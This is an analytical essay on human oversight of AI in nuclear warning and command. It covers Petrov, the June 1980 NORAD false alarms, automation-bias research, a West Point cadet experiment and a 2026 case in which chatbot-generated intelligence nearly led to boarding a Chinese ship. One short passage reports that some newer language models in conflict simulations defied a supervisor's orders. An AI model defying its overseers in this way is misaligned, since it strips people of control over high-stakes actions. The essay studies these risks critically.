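Most researchers who see benefits in AI still want a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could make nuclear deterrence more stable, insist on a human in the loop for choosing targets and using the weapons. So the practical disagreement is mainly about the warning stage, where Petrov worked.

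### Why a government might remove the person

Schwartz and Horowitz's own experiments are about threats, not the accuracy of warnings. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would be suicidal, because the other side expects someone to back down at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that a leader could make such a threat more believable by handing the launch to a machine. They compare this to a game of chicken where two drivers race towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the car.

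Three surveys in Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance, tested the idea. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO action.

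In the first two surveys, each member of the public saw one version of the explicit threat. The second survey was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In the third, members of Parliament (MPs) saw both versions in random order. The table compares responses to the automated threat with responses to the non-automated one.

| Respondents | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO acts | Support for defying the threat | Expected chance of accidental use |
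|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of the MPs who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Both groups put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent, yet the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

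The results are uneven, and survey answers are a limited guide to what politicians would do in a real crisis. Still, the results point to a problem that the argument from Petrov leaves out. A person who might refuse to launch protects against false alarms but also makes a threat less believable, so a government that wanted to frighten its enemies could have a reason to remove that person. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they do not recommend this, and they suggest international agreements to prevent it.

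### What governments have promised

In the best-known agreement, a short statement made in Peru in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of enforcement. It also does not cover warning systems, so either country could replace an officer like Petrov with software without violating it.

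The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. A warning officer's report would presumably count as informing. In December 2024 the annual American defence act added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such decisions.

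Schwartz and Horowitz list the United States, China, Britain and France, but not Russia, as countries that have committed to limiting AI in nuclear command.

These promises are also hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz compare them with the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors have no equivalent test for AI, and a government could change its launch-control software without any visible sign. Older agreements are also disappearing. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

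## Whether a person in the loop catches a machine's error

The argument from Petrov's story depends on the assumptions that a person will notice when a warning computer is wrong and that another machine in the person's place would not. Petrov's night is weak evidence for either assumption because it is a single case, known mostly from his own interviews. Two American false alarms in June 1980 are much better documented.

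### The false alarms of June 1980

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs both incidents from declassified documents and a report to the Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) received data from every American warning satellite and radar. It sent its analysis to three other command centres: the Pentagon's, a backup in Maryland and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. These three centres also got data directly from the sensors designed to detect missiles launched from submarines. A duty officer at any of them could therefore compare NORAD's analysis on one set of displays with some of the sensor data on another.

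The table gives the main events of 3 June in Eastern time, though the documents disagree on some details.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 missiles launched from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, 200. |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. |
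| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared. The crews shut down the engines but stay on board. |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles launched from submarines. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference, a routine call between the command centres. |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false. |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in more senior people. |
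| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 2:54 | NORAD gives a formal "no". |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, 32 minutes after the first false reading. |

At one point a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 missiles as having already landed. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC had also phoned NORAD before the crews got their order and been told there was no sign of a launch.

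The sensors had worked correctly. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message with the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits were working, and a faulty 47-cent chip was inserting the digit 2 into these messages at random. Podvig notes that this fault does not explain every false figure.

After the first alarm, NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce the error. The error returned on 6 June, either because of these efforts or by coincidence. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. This time the Pentagon's conference ended within four minutes of the first false reading, but SAC took another 13 minutes to end its alert.

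Podvig concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". But people did stop both incidents. No bomber took off, and nobody convened the highest-level conference, which would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater also defended SAC's first order to the crews, and Podvig grants that starting the engines was arguably reversible.

The reply is right about the outcome but doesn't explain why the first incident took half an hour to end. Hart and Goldwater write that by the time of the conference every command post was convinced the data were wrong. The duty officer still raised the level of the alert, and an aircraft took off. The senators interpret the upgrade as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous. On either reading, the officers had noticed the error well before they managed to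 stop its effects.

The officers' procedures made it easier to raise an alert than to end one. The duty controller at Strategic Air Command (SAC) could order aircraft engines started on his own authority, but according to the Defense Department, SAC's commander-in-chief had them shut down. Podvig says the officers' checklists had no option for "I don't trust this thing".

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm, that five missiles were too few for a real attack, would not have helped the staff at Strategic Air Command in 1980, because their display showed hundreds of missiles and then thousands. They had better clues in the displays, which did not match the sensors or one another.

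### Why people trust a machine that is wrong

Near misses make human oversight look more reliable than it is, because a false alarm counts as a near miss only if somebody stops it. In 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019).

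The investigators blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alert, as the Patriot crews did, or to miss a real problem because the system gave no alert. Both errors occurred in flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues describe. Participants using a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems it had not flagged, and followed it even when their training suggested that the plane was in danger.

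A more reliable machine can make the bias stronger. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is understandable, since someone who has checked a machine many times and found no errors has little reason to check it again.

Whether this cancels out the benefit of the better machine depends on the numbers. Suppose that a machine makes 100 errors a year and its operators catch 80, so 20 get through. Engineers then improve the machine until it makes only 30 errors, but the operators relax and catch 3. Now 27 get through, and the improvement has made things worse. If the engineers had cut the errors to 10, at most 10 could have got through, even with the operators asleep. (These figures are invented.)

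People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Petrov's scepticism would have been the same kind of mistake if the missiles had been real.

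### An experiment with West Point cadets

Most research on automation bias studies civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point to take an online survey, and 236 completed it. They had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

After five practice rounds, each cadet identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right in half of these conditions and wrong in the other half, regardless of how the adviser was described.

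The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's recommendation, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

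Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably inflated, because the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it.

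The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but in this experiment that adviser was no more likely to be right. An officer who does the same could be most easily misled by a system with an excellent record.

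The results are encouraging about military training, but they do not prove that it made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. The experiment did not measure whether people miss problems that a machine fails to flag.

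In the easier rounds, participants could also look at the aircraft and check the answer themselves, whereas Petrov had no reliable way to see the missile fields.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN disclosed a more recent failure. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a report circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

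The report was false. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst also used AI to write up this conclusion in the military's usual format for intelligence.

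Armed American personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the interception. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

People therefore caught this error too, but only late. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's report does not explain exactly how they discovered it. There is no public account of who asked for the second look or why. If the rules required one before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though late. If someone happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck, as Petrov thought it had in 1983. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

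Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who was the first person in the loop and passed the error on. It fits the officers who prepared the boarding less well, because they may not have known that a chatbot was involved, in which case they could hardly have been on guard against its mistakes. The report they had was in the usual format, which according to Schuler apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

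Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI. They failed to question where their data came from or to tell colleagues how uncertain it was. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it.

### Whether a machine would have noticed

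The other assumption in the argument is that a machine would have missed the error in 1983. Putin went further and said any algorithm would have treated the signal as grounds for a strike. Both claims are about machines in general, but a fixed detection rule and a system that weighs context would fail in different ways.

The computer at Serpukhov-15 used a fixed rule, comparing each bright object with the known features of a rocket flame. According to Horowitz and colleagues, such systems are often reliable in predictable settings but tend to do badly in new situations because they can only follow the rules they have. The computer faced a new situation when high clouds reflected the sun at an unlucky angle.

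Engineers could have added more rules. A rule requiring at least fifty missiles would have blocked the 1983 alarm, but not the June 1980 false alarms that showed 200 and 2,020 missiles. A rule requiring the sensors to agree with NORAD's count would have blocked the 1980 false alarms almost at once. A similar check would have been much less useful in 1983, because the false reading came from the satellite itself and ground radar could not have contradicted it for about twenty minutes.

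A simple machine could therefore have caught either error if its designers had foreseen it. Each rule also has a drawback. A rule requiring a minimum number of missiles would miss a real attack that used fewer, such as a few weapons aimed at the country's leaders.

A system that weighed context could combine the satellite's reading with the position of the sun, the weather over Montana and the satellite's record of faults, perhaps faster than Petrov could have done. But like Petrov, it would depend on its starting estimate of how likely an attack was. Weighing context can also create an error. The chatbot in the ship case used several sources and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

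The experiments with language models that Fujimoto and Benz describe do not settle whether a model would have done Petrov's job better. The models chose actions in a conflict, as a leader would after accepting a warning, and did not assess the warning itself. Some of the newer models defied a supervisor's orders. Such independence is dangerous in a machine with poor judgment, although people admire Petrov for departing from his instructions.

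A closer test would give a model an alarm like Oko's, along with the satellite's record, the weather and the state of relations between the two countries, and ask it to estimate the probability that missiles were on their way. Some of the alarms would have to be real, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by calling every alarm false. The testers would also have to change the details of Petrov's story. It is so widely told that it was probably in the model's training data, and the model could give the right answer about five missiles from memory.

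### What Petrov had that other overseers may lack

Petrov knew the machine's faults because he worked on its software. Most people who supervise an AI system will not know it that well. The people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, according to *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks.

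Knowledge of past faults may also be less useful with AI. Oko's malfunction produced a specific warning that missiles were in the air, which the next half hour would prove or disprove. According to Kahn and colleagues, AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs with no obvious sign of failure. If an AI system wrongly indicated that an enemy was preparing to attack, events might never prove it wrong. Podvig imagines the officers of June 1980 looking at an AI's assessment of the situation instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have helped them if nobody there knew how the AI had produced it.

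An overseer also needs evidence that does not come from the machine. SAC's officers had the sensor displays, and the officials in the ship case could go back to the original intelligence. Petrov had less, since the telescope was a poor check and radar confirmation would have come too late. AI could weaken this protection without replacing anyone. NTI notes that it is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. If the same system has processed both the satellite data and the intelligence reports, an officer learns little from their agreement.

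Petrov decided within five minutes, which gave him time to ask his crew for a quick check of the system but not a full one. AI can shorten the time available, because militaries adopt it partly to act faster. Before 2026, twenty people in an American Army unit used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the Iraq War. That leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

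On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike 1,000 targets, or about one every minute and a half. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data, though Maven's role is still unclear. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system so that it rechecks its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

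Finally, a person who sees an error must be able to act on it. Petrov could phone headquarters and call the alarm false, even if that went beyond his instructions. In June 1980 the officers stopped believing the alert, but their own procedures still carried it forward. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if military commanders write procedures that require more trust in an AI algorithm than its accuracy warrants, they are at fault, and training operators to be sceptical will not fix the problem.

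Governments could look for these weaknesses through *fail-safe reviews*, which are regular, independent and comprehensive checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental or unauthorised use. In September 2026 NTI called on every country with nuclear weapons to carry out new reviews that take AI into account. It argued that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, for example that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate them and that human judgment remains central.

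Besides confirming that a person's approval appears on the chart, reviewers could feed false reports into an exercise and record how long the staff took to notice them, what evidence they used and whether anyone below the top commander could end the alert. The exercise would have to run on equipment with no connection to the live system. In 1978 a Soviet commander's training programme sent a false alarm to the General Staff, and NORAD's attempt to reproduce a fault in its own equipment may have sent American bomber crews back to their aircraft on 6 June 1980.
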